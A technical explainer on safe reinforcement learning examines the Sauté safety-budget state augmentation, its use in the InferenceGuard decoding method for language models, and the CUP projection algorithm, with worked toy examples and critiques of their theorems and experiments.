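CUP is designed to avoid the approximations in CPO and PCPO. Like PCPO, it first improves the policy and then projects it. Yang and colleagues point out in the CUP paper that PCPO, like CPO, replaces the original problem with a convex approximation. Both methods also rely on $H^{-1}$. CUP carries out both steps with first-order gradients, so it needs neither the linear model of the cost nor $H^{-1}$.

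P3O was meant to remove the separate machinery for enforcing the cost limit. It replaces the Lagrange multiplier, which is adjusted during training and can lag behind the cost, with a fixed-weight penalty that applies only when the cost exceeds the limit. It also uses PPO's clipping in place of CPO's trust region. However, the designer has to choose the penalty weight. Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods need careful tuning, often with large weights, and otherwise produce policies that are too cautious or that keep exceeding the limit.

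## How does Sauté put the remaining safety budget into the state?

Sauté, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining safety budget to the state the agent observes and takes away the agent's reward once it has exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues implement this as a wrapper, a layer of software between the environment and the agent, so the learning algorithm doesn't change. PPO or TRPO can run on top of it without a Lagrange multiplier or a second value estimate for cost.

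### A running balance

An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of an episode, which nobody knows until the episode ends. But costs are never negative, so once the running total passes the limit $d$, it can't come back down. The final total is therefore at or under $d$ exactly when the running total is at or under $d$ after every step, and the agent can track the running total during the episode.

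If $c_m$ is the cost at step $m$ and $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for costs, the budget left after step $t$ is

$$w_t = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t} \gamma_l^m c_m.$$

Updating $w_t$ requires knowing $t$, because the discount on each cost depends on when it occurs. Sootla and colleagues remove this dependence by tracking a rescaled balance, $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma_l^t$. Substituting gives

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma_l^t c_t}{\gamma_l^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

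This balance is the safety state. Dividing by $\gamma_l$ makes up for the discount on later costs. Suppose the limit is 3, $\gamma_l$ is 0.9, and the first step costs 1. The remaining budget is 2, but the safety state is $2/0.9 \approx 2.22$, because a cost of 2.22 at the next step would be discounted to 2.

The next safety state depends only on the current one and the current step's cost. The enlarged state $(s_t, z_t)$ is therefore still Markov, and the agent needs no other memory of past costs.

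With $\gamma_l = 1$, which Sootla and colleagues used for Sauté in all their experiments, the rule is plain subtraction. In the ten-step task the safety state goes from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 as the agent takes its risky actions. Neural networks learn more easily from inputs of similar size, and a budget might be 10 in one task and 80 in another, so the code divides everything by $d$:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = 1.$$

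The values in the ten-step task become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With $\gamma_l = 1$, the normalised state stays between 0 and 1 until the agent exceeds the safety budget, then goes negative.

### What overspending costs the agent

Seeing the balance gives the agent no reason to respect it, so Sauté also changes the reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

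The designer picks the penalty $n$. (Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward, so their replacement value is $+n$.) In the ideal problem, $n$ is infinite.

The best policy for the ten-step task now follows by working backwards from the end. With $k$ steps left and a balance of $z$, the most that an agent can earn without overspending is

$$V(k, z) = 0.4k + 0.6\min(k, z),$$

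which is 5.8 for $k = 10$ and $z = 3$. A risky action earns 0.6 more than a safe one, but it uses up a unit of budget that would have earned the same 0.6 later. The agent therefore has no preference about when to take its three risky actions, and the slightest discounting of rewards makes it take them first and then stop. A fixed policy that can't see the budget can earn only 4 under the same guarantee.

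The formula as printed has a loophole, because $z_t$ is the balance *before* the cost of the current action is subtracted. This is harmless in the theory, where episodes never end and the penalty arrives one step later. In practice episodes do end, so an action that exceeds the budget on the last step is never penalized. In the ten-step task, the agent could take three risky actions, then six safe ones, then a fourth risky one. It would earn 6.4 and break the limit in every episode, whatever the value of $n$.

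Testing the balance after the subtraction closes the loophole. OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, does this in its version of Sauté, so an agent that overspends on the last step loses that step's reward. OmniSafe's test also requires the balance to be above zero, so spending exactly the whole budget counts as a violation. An agent trained this way on the ten-step task should stop after two risky actions and earn 5.2. Setting the limit to 3.5 would allow it to take a third risky action.

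Discounting the cost can again let the agent exceed its budget without penalty at the end of the episode. OmniSafe reduces the budget to its discounted value, assuming the agent uses it evenly over the episode. For the ten-step task with $\gamma_l = 0.9$, that value is 1.95. Four risky actions in the last four steps have a discounted cost of only 1.83, so the agent can take them without penalty. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$, the budget is 2.87 and those actions cost 3.71, so the agent would be penalized. In a 1,000-step episode, the discount factor has to be much closer to 1 to prevent such late overspending.

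Once an agent has overspent its safety budget, it gets a reshaped reward of $-n$ at every remaining step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further harm. In the ten-step task, an agent that has taken a fourth risky action loses no reward by taking a fifth. If it can end the episode early, for instance by falling over, it will get a higher return by doing so. A Lagrangian penalty, by contrast, lowers the reward for each further unit of cost.

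### What the theorems guarantee

Sootla and colleagues prove three results about this construction. Theorem 1 covers environments without randomness, where a policy that is optimal for the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form, or the reshaped problem with an infinite penalty is optimal for all three. This holds because the multiplier in the Lagrangian can grow without limit when the constraint is violated, which has the same effect as an infinite penalty.

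Theorem 2 allows randomness but requires $n$ to be finite. Under mild continuity conditions on the environment, the reshaped problem satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V_n(s,z) = \max_a \Big( \tilde{r}_n(s,z,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_n(s',z')\big] \Big),$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ are the next state and the next balance. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. PPO, TRPO and most other modern algorithms estimate values on the assumption that such an equation holds, so the theorem gives them a licence to run on Sauté's environment. It also shows that the best policy needs only $s$ and $z$ as inputs. The second half of the theorem says that as $n$ grows, the optimal values $V_n$ move steadily towards those of the infinite-penalty problem.

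Theorem 3 gives the safety guarantee, which applies only when $n$ is infinite. If the reshaped problem has an optimal policy whose expected cost is finite, that policy is also optimal for the problem with the almost-sure constraint. Any positive probability of exceeding the safety budget would make the expected cost infinite, so the policy must exceed it with probability zero. Since the policy also optimises the same objective as the constrained problem, it is the best of the policies that almost surely stay within the budget.

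Nobody can train with an infinite penalty, though, and a finite one only deters violations that are likely enough. Suppose the risky action in the ten-step task incurs its cost with probability $q$ instead of always. An agent with no budget left reaches the last step, and the wrapper tests the balance after the action. The safe action earns 0.4, and the risky one earns $(1-q) - qn$ on average. The agent gambles whenever

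$$n < \frac{0.6 - q}{q}.$$

A penalty of 5 is enough to deter the agent when $q = 0.1$, but the designer needs 59 when $q = 0.01$ and 599 when $q = 0.001$. For any finite penalty $n$, the risk is still worth taking if $q$ is small enough.

So the Bellman equation holds for finite $n$ and the guarantee for infinite $n$, and only the convergence of the values connects them. Sootla and colleagues expect a large $n$ to give a good approximation in many practical cases, but acknowledge that it may not in some settings. All three theorems also describe optimal policies. A neural network trained for a few hundred rounds on samples is at best close to optimal, and the theorems don't establish how often a nearly optimal policy exceeds the safety budget.

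### Older ways of adding to the state

Adding a variable to the state lets an agent respond to its own history. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this technique back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility. Sootla and colleagues took their version from a 2005 paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski on classical control, in which a controller has a limited total amount of energy and tracks how much remains. Daryin and Kurzhanski assumed that the controller has the equations of the system, which a reinforcement-learning agent lacks.

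A more similar approach comes from work on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of episodes. An agent optimizing CVaR has to track how badly the current episode is going. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that it doesn't need the whole history to do this. According to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), their result means that one additional number is enough, the amount left of an initial budget. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) gives the update as $(z + r)/\gamma$, which has the same form as Sauté's but adds rewards where Sauté subtracts costs.

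Chow and colleagues built on this in 2017 to handle a constraint on the CVaR of the cost. Their additional state follows the same update rule as Sauté's safety state, but it starts from a threshold that the algorithm has to find during training, whereas Sauté's starts from the cost limit. They also kept a Lagrange multiplier, and they penalized overspending once, at the end of the episode, in proportion to the amount. Sauté's penalty begins as soon as the agent has overspent, which gives the learning algorithm an earlier signal. Late signals are a known difficulty with the CVaR approach. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* mentions that researchers often resort to capping rewards or to special training schedules.

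Work on CVaR continues. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists extensions of the same running total to other risk measures. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses that total with rewards from human feedback that may be faulty.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, puts the Lagrange multiplier into the state instead. The policy becomes $\pi(s, \lambda)$, and the multiplier keeps changing while the agent acts. On the ten-step task, such an agent would alternate between all-risky and all-safe episodes, the same cycle that keeps the ordinary Lagrangian method from settling. The cycle is acceptable here because only its average cost has to meet the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee with probability one, but it covers only this long-run average. Individual episodes can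 still have a cost of 10, so the method suits a limit on average pollution better than one on collisions per trip.

None of these additions, including Sauté's, directly shows whether the remaining budget is enough. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake still has its full budget, but it will exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* addresses this by computing the smallest budget with which an agent can act safely from each state. An agent that knows this minimum can ignore every state in which its remaining budget is too low. Sauté's agent has to learn to recognize these states from the penalties it receives when it crashes.

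### Tests on pendulums and a robot arm

For the main comparisons, Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. They scored policies on the original reward, without the penalty, and plotted both the average cost and the spread of costs over episodes.

The first task was to swing a pendulum upright, with a cost for coming near a certain angle and a budget of 30 per episode. They added Sauté to PPO, to TRPO and to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old data. None of the three exceeded the budget in any evaluation episode, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms all did in some. Sauté also kept two model-based methods within the budget, at some loss of reward. (These methods, MBPO and PETS, learn to predict the environment and use the predictions to choose or improve their actions.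 PETS had only 25 evaluation episodes per run.)

Five runs of 100 episodes can't establish Sootla and colleagues' claim that the Sauté policies are safe with probability one on this task. A policy that exceeds the safety budget once in every 200 episodes, on average, has about an 8% chance of completing 500 episodes without a violation. Violations were still rare in these runs, and much rarer than with the other methods.

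In a double pendulum task with a budget of 40, an agent that incurs less cost also earns less reward. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian favoured reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but some episodes looked like those of an agent with no constraint. A constraint on average cost allows this even when the physics is deterministic. Sauté had the best overall performance, even though the researchers ran it with default settings and searched for better ones for TRPO-Lagrangian.

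The experiments also included Reacher, in which a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a region, and two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot drives to a goal around hazards. The numbers below are from episodes recorded during training, with TRPO as the underlying algorithm. "CVaR-Lagrangian" constrains the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. The safety budget was 10 in Reacher and 20 in Point Goal, the Safety Gym task where the robot is a simple point.

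| Method | Reacher: reward | Reacher: mean cost | Reacher: 99th-percentile cost | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: mean cost | Point Goal: 99th-percentile cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | −60.85 | 18.15 | 19.36 | 2.89 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95 | 13.18 | 2.93 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.44 | 14.85 | 2.96 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| PID-Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68 | 10.94 | 2.90 | 18.24 | 59.78 |
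| CVaR-Lagrangian | −60.91 | 7.81 | 17.41 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 33.02 |
| Sauté | −61.35 | 4.51 | 9.12 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

In Reacher, Sauté is the only method whose 99th-percentile cost is under the budget. Its reward, which has a spread of 0.44, is the lowest of the six methods but only 0.5 below that of unconstrained TRPO. CPO meets its constraint on mean cost almost exactly, at 9.95 against a limit of 10. The Lagrangian methods did not converge in this task, so their results are weaker evidence.

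### Safety Gym and the unspent budget

The Point Goal results are harder to interpret. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of TRPO without a constraint, so CPO and the Lagrangian methods, which limit only the average, had almost nothing to correct and behaved much like plain TRPO. Their 99th-percentile costs of 55 to 60 show that an average constraint doesn't limit the cost of the worst episodes, but they don't show that these methods fail to limit average cost. The tuning also favoured Sauté here, since the researchers tuned its settings but ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on defaults.

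Sauté's mean cost of 0.19 is strange for an agent with a budget of 20. A 99th percentile of zero means that about 99 episodes in 100 had no cost, so the rest must have averaged around 19 or more. The agent apparently learned to avoid the hazards instead of using its budget. In the ten-step task, this would be like never taking the risky action even when the state shows a full budget.

Sauté's average reward was only slightly lower, at 2.77 against 2.96 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Sootla and colleagues report that most of its episodes earned as much as those of TRPO-Lagrangian. The average was pulled down by a few outliers in which the agent appears to have given up on the task to stay safe. A few others exceeded the budget. The results were similar in Car Goal, where a car replaces the point robot. Sauté had a mean cost of 0.22 and a reward of 2.81 there, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of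 16.65 and a reward of 2.91.

Part of the difficulty may come from the rewards in Safety Gym, which are close to zero at each step because its designers shaped them for algorithms like TRPO and PPO. Sauté replaces the reward, and a new value out of proportion to the original rewards can disrupt training. The agent also learns from 46 inputs in Point Goal and 56 in Car Goal, many of them distance readings, so it can easily overlook one more number, the remaining safety budget.

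### Removing the parts

Sauté has two parts, the safety state and the reshaped reward, and Sootla and colleagues removed each in turn on the double pendulum. Without the reshaped reward, the agent behaved like ordinary TRPO, because its state included the remaining budget but its reward did not depend on that budget.

Without the safety state, the agent became too cautious. Its costs fell far below the budget, and it did much worse at the task. The same thing happens in the ten-step task. If an agent can't see its balance but receives $-10$ at every step on which it has overspent, its best fixed policy takes the risky action about 8% of the time and spends only about a quarter of the budget on average. As the penalty grows, the agent takes the risky action even less often, and its return approaches 4.

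On the single pendulum, however, removing the safety state did little harm. Episodes all began from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of its budget by the same stage of every swing, and it could roughly infer what was left from its ordinary observations. Likewise, an agent with a clock in the ten-step task could take its risky actions in the first three steps without counting them. The safety state matters most when starting positions or chance events make episodes differ, so a researcher who tests only on a task without such variation could conclude that it is useless.

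In theory, $n$ should be as large as possible, but very large values work less well in practice. Sootla and colleagues tried six values on the double pendulum with a budget of 40. The average return was 74.9 with $n = 0$, rose to 84.0 with $n = 1{,}000$, and fell to 76.4 with $n = 100{,}000$. Violations became rarer as $n$ rose from 0 to 100, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers attribute this to numerical problems. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a value network has to represent ordinary returns of up to 100 and penalties that add up to 10 million with the same few weights.

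However, the choice of $n$ made fairly little difference. The 95th-percentile cost was between 39.4 and 39.7 for all six values. Even $n = 0$ worked reasonably well, presumably because an agent that exceeds its safety budget loses all later reward, a substantial penalty when rewards are positive. If rewards were negative, replacing them with zero would encourage the agent to exceed the budget. Applying Sauté to a new task therefore requires knowing the range of the task's rewards.

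### Changing the budget after training

Because the cost limit sets only the starting value of the safety state, a user can change it without retraining the policy. Sootla and colleagues tested policies trained with a budget of 60 on budgets of 40 and 80. They performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes went over the limit.

A trained agent should adapt more easily to a smaller budget than to a larger one. An agent trained with a budget of 3 in the ten-step task has often had a remaining budget of 2, though never on the first step. It has never had a remaining budget of 5, so its behavior there depends on how its network extrapolates. Training on many budgets reduces this reliance on extrapolation. When the researchers drew a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode, the resulting policies kept to the limit better than those trained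 only on 60. Simmer, a follow-up method from *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, changes the budget on a schedule during training.

A Lagrangian agent needs more training to adapt to a new cost limit, because the limit affects the multiplier during training but is not an input to the policy. Sauté, however, needs one additional input for every constraint, which enlarges the space the agent has to explore. Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints at once, and they concede that a Lagrangian method may learn from fewer samples.

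### The same budget for language models

Safe RLHF limits average harm because a limit on every response seemed too hard to train for. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims to limit the harm of every response, using Sauté's safety state. Its method, InferenceGuard, controls how the language model generates each response without changing the model's weights.

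When the method is applied to a language model, writing a response is an episode. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A cost model scores the unfinished response for harm, and the remaining budget follows the same rule as before, $z_{t+1} = (z_t - c_t)/\gamma$. A response that has used up its budget gets a large penalty $n$ in place of its normal score.

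InferenceGuard searches for a high-scoring response by sampling several continuations of a few tokens each from the language model, keeping the best, and repeating this until the response is complete. It evaluates unfinished responses with a critic, a small network that takes the language model's internal activations and $z$ as input. The critic predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how good the finished response will be. A continuation's score is its predicted quality if the predicted chance of finishing within the budget is above one half, and the penalty otherwise. When every continuation looks unsafe, InferenceGuard samples again and bans the tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions.

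The critic learns from five complete responses per training prompt, which the unmodified language model generated. It predicts safety and quality separately, so the designer can change $n$ without retraining it, which is not possible with the original Sauté.

The budget helps only if the search looks ahead. Ji and colleagues also considered adding the safety state $z$ to two methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective. It had no influence on the choice of token while it was positive, and it could not become positive again once it had turned negative.

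InferenceGuard was tested on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with a budget of 10 per response. With Alpaca-7B, the chat model that Safe RLHF also started from, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, all responses stayed within the budget and earned the highest rewards of any method in the comparison. The alternatives included several search methods with a Lagrangian penalty. Some had a reasonable average cost, but all let some responses exceed the budget and were needlessly cautious with responses that were already safe.

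The 91.04% result means that about one response in eleven went over the limit, which is disappointing for a method described in its title as almost surely safe. The theorem behind that claim assumes an infinite penalty and an optimal policy, as Sootla and colleagues' theorem does. A search that samples a limited number of continuations from an unsafe model may never find a safe one. The perfect score with Beaver-7B-v3 is partly due to the model's earlier training, so it is less informative about the search. Both figures also depend on scores from a cost model, the same kind of signal that InferenceGuard optimises against, and people might have judged some responses differently. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

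## How does CUP correct a policy update that breaks the cost limit?

Unlike Sauté, which changes the agent's observations and rewards, CUP (constrained update projection) changes the policy update. It uses the usual constraint on average cost. Each update first tries to increase reward without considering the cost limit. If the resulting policy appears to exceed the limit, a second step replaces it with the closest policy that meets the limit.

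PCPO already worked this way, and Yang and colleagues designed CUP to do the same with ordinary gradients. They also wanted a safety bound that, unlike CPO's, covers the kind of advantage estimate researchers use in practice.

### Overshoot and return

Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, the first step looks for an intermediate policy

$$\pi_{k+\frac12} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[\rho\,A\big] - \alpha_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\big]}\Big\}.$$

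The first term is the usual surrogate for reward, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio between the new policy and the old. The second term penalizes the new policy's distance from the old one with weight $\alpha_k$, whereas TRPO set a maximum distance.

The second step is the projection:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; D\big(\pi,\, \pi_{k+\frac12}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d,$$

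$$C_k(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[\rho\,A_C\big] + \beta_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\big]}.$$

$D$ is a measure of distance, for which Yang and colleagues use the KL divergence. $C_k$ is a surrogate for the new policy's cost, computed from the old policy's data. It starts from the old policy's cost and adds the change predicted from the cost advantages. The fraction in front converts a per-step average into a per-episode total. The last term allows for prediction error and grows as the new policy moves away from the old one.

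Suppose the agent in the ten-step task takes the risky action with probability $p = 0.25$, so its average cost is 2.5 and its average return is 5.5. The first step of the update raises $p$ to 0.40. The cost advantage is 0.75 for the risky action and −0.25 for the safe one, so the predicted change in cost is $10 \times (0.40 \times 0.75 - 0.60 \times 0.25) = 1.5$. That would bring the cost to 4 and the return to 6.4. With $\beta_k = 0$, the projection's constraint is $10p \le 3$, and the closest policy that meets it has $p = 0.30$. The agent ends the update with a cost of 3 and a return of 5.8. It never has to act on the intermediate policy with $p = 0.40$.

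A positive $\beta_k$ leaves a safety margin. With $\beta_k = 5$, the projection moves $p$ back to about 0.278, where the average cost is 2.78. The margin is unnecessary in the ten-step task because the prediction is exact there, but it is needed for a robot, whose cost estimates are inexact.

The value of 0.40 comes from PPO's clipping, which Yang and colleagues use instead of the distance penalty in their practical version of the first step. With a clipping range of 0.2, the safe action's probability can fall from 0.75 to 0.60, which puts $p$ at 0.40. The formula with the distance penalty could not have produced this step. Near the current policy, the square root of the KL divergence and the gain in reward both grow in proportion to the size of the change. The best choice is to keep the current policy if $\alpha_k$ is above roughly 0.42, and to jump to a $p$ of nearly 0.6 if it is just below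 that value.

### Estimating an advantage from noisy episodes

Both steps need advantages, which the agent has to estimate. It usually trains a value network $V$ to predict the return from each state, and computes the temporal-difference (TD) error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

$\delta_t$ is the reward plus the network's predicted value of the next state, minus its predicted value of the current state, $V(s_t)$. It is a good estimate of the action's advantage if the network is accurate, but any errors in the predictions carry over into the estimate. The alternative is to add up all the rewards that followed the action and subtract $V(s_t)$. This relies on the network much less, but the estimate then includes the randomness of every later step.

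Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and others introduced in a 2016 paper, combines the two:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm G})^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}.$$

The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm G}$ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The sum equals the first TD error when $\lambda_{\mathrm G}$ is 0, and the full return minus $V(s_t)$ when it is 1.

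The ten-step task shows how $\lambda_{\mathrm G}$ affects the advantage estimate. With $p = 0.25$ and no discounting, a risky first action has a true advantage of $1 - 0.55 = 0.45$. Suppose the network overestimates the value of the next state by 0.5. With $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 0$, the estimate is 0.95, more than double the true value. With $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 1$, the error cancels because the following TD error subtracts the same overestimated value, but the estimate then depends on nine more random choices, which give it a standard deviation of 0.78. Setting $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 0.95$ reduces the network's error to 0.025 and gives a standard deviation of 0.61.

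CUP computes the cost advantages with the same formula, using costs in place of rewards and a second value network. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda_{\mathrm G}$ to 0.95 for both reward and cost advantages, with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the weight on later TD errors halves about every 11 steps.

### A bound that counts the states

Achiam and colleagues proved CPO's bound for plain advantages. Later methods, including FOCOPS, used GAE in their code without a theory to support it. Yang and colleagues set out to supply that theory and describe their work as the first rigorous analysis of surrogates that use GAE.

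Their Theorem 1 splits the difference in return between two policies into a part that old data can measure and an error. The measurable part reweights the old policy's TD errors by the probability ratios. The error depends on how differently the two policies distribute their time over the states, multiplied by the size of the TD errors. The same argument applied to cost gives an upper bound on the new policy's cost. With the constants collected, it is

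$$J_C(\pi') \;\le\; J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\rho\,\hat A_C\big] + K\,\epsilon_C\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi')\big],$$

$$K = \frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm G})\big(\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm G}(|\mathcal S|-1)+1\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm G})}{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm G}}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Moving $p$ from 0.25 to 0.30 gives a distance of 0.05. The average distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so a bound that uses the distance can be rewritten to use the KL divergence, which is why square roots appear in CUP's two steps. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average size of a cost TD error in any state, and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

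When $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 0$, $K$ no longer depends on the number of states and becomes $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The result then matches the one CPO is based on, which is what Yang and colleagues mean when they claim to unify the earlier bounds.

With $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 0.95$, a value Yang and colleagues used, and ten states, $K$ is about 9,400. This improves on CPO, but with 22 or more states it is worse. Three sensor readings with 100 possible values each give a million states, for which $K$ is about 930 million. The joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot are continuous, so there are infinitely many states and the bound is infinite. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in any of the robot tasks on which Yang and colleagues tested CUP.

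The formula also gives an impossible result at $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 1$. $K$ is then zero for any finite number of states, so the surrogate would be exact however much the new policy changed the states that the agent visits. It can't be exact, because old data isn't enough to determine how often a new policy will reach a given state. The error arises because the proof uses the states that the old policy visits, instead of those that the new one would visit, for the steps over which GAE looks ahead. At $\lambda_{\mathrm G} = 0$, GAE doesn't look ahead, so CPO's bound doesn't have this problem.

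In an earlier version of the paper, a preprint from February 2022, the number of states had the opposite effect on the bound. *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) expanded the acronym as "conservative update policy" and claimed tighter bounds than those of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS. Its error term had the number of states and actions in the denominator, so the bound became tighter as the environment became more complicated. The later paper moved the number of states to the numerator and claims to unify CPO's bound instead of improving on it.

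### Shrinking the margin doesn't shrink the violation

Suppose the cost bound did hold with a usable constant. How large should $\beta_k$ be? Write $\beta^*$ for $K\epsilon_C/\sqrt{2}$, the coefficient that the bound puts on the square root of the KL divergence. If $\beta_k = \beta^*$, the surrogate $C_k$ is an upper bound on the true cost, and any policy that passes the projection is within the limit. If $\beta_k$ is smaller, the surrogate covers only part of the possible error, and the bound gives

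$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + (\beta^* - \beta_k)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k+1})\big]}.$$

CUP's main safety result, Theorem 2, is different. In the same notation it is

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \beta_k\,\beta^*\sqrt{\chi_k},$$

where $\chi_k$ is the average KL divergence between $\pi_k$ and the intermediate policy. Yang and colleagues conclude that if $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ both shrink to zero over training, the policy improves steadily and ends up safe.

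If $\beta^* = 20$ and an update has a KL divergence of 0.01, the cost surrogate could be wrong by up to $20\sqrt{0.01} = 2$.

| $\beta_k$ | Allowance in the surrogate | Possible excess over the limit | Excess allowed by Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Theorem 2 gives its strongest guarantee when the safety margin is gone, which is backwards. The proof in the paper's Appendix G inserts $\beta_k$ as a factor into the cost bound, but the bound as stated and proved earlier has no such factor. Another appendix ties $\beta$ to a coefficient much like $\beta^*$, which stays above zero as long as the cost TD errors do. So the asymptotic guarantee doesn't follow. The possible excess over the cost limit would vanish if the updates kept getting smaller, but letting $\alpha_k$ go to zero removes the penalty that keeps them small.

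Appendix G also assumes that the current policy is within the limit, in order to show that the projected policy is at least as close to $\pi_k$ as the intermediate policy was. This holds for the update from 0.25 to 0.40 to 0.30. But from $p = 0.5$, where the cost is 5, clipping takes the first step to 0.6 and the projection then moves the policy to 0.3. The KL divergence from the old policy rises from 0.020 after the first step to 0.087 after the projection. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of update, which an agent makes when it starts training over the limit.

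### The multiplier comes back

A constrained minimisation over the weights of a neural network needs some practical method, and Yang and colleagues chose a Lagrangian one. They rewrite the projection as

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{ D\big(\pi,\,\pi_{k+\frac12}\big) + \nu\,\big(C_k(\pi) - d\big)\Big\},$$

with $\nu$ as a multiplier on the excess cost. Their proof that the two problems are equivalent requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. They argue that the current policy always does, because $C_k$ is zero there. By their own definition, though, $C_k$ at the current policy equals its cost, so the argument works only if that policy is already under the limit. When it isn't, a positive $\beta_k$ can even leave the projection without a solution. From $p = 0.5$ in the ten-step task, no value of $p$ satisfies the constraint if $\beta_k$ is 3.

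The code avoids this problem by leaving $\beta_k$ out. In the published algorithm, the projection minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{k+\frac12}\,\|\,\pi\big)[s_t] + \nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm G}}{1-\gamma}\,\rho_t\,\hat A_{C,t}\Big\}$$

over a batch of $T$ steps. The first term holds the policy near the intermediate one, and the second pushes it away from costly actions. The multiplier $\nu$ then follows the ordinary Lagrangian rule, with a step size $\eta$ and the measured cost of the old policy. An exact update of $\nu$ would also include the change in cost that the surrogate predicts for the new policy. Yang and colleagues drop it because the new policy is close to the old one, so the change should be about zero. But that change is what the projection is there to correct. In the update from 0.25 to 0.40 it was 1.5, half the cost limit.

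The table shows the difference when the practical version runs on the ten-step task. It uses the published step size ($\eta = 0.01$) and starting value ($\nu = 0$), and assumes a clipping range of 0.2, exact measurements and an exact solution of each step.

| Update | Cost before | $\nu$ | $p$ after the first step | $p$ after the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
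| 3 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The projection does nothing in the first update, because the old policy was under the limit and the multiplier is still zero. Six policies in a row then have an average cost above 3. This is the familiar delay of the Lagrangian method, which Belouadah and colleagues call the dual-lag effect.

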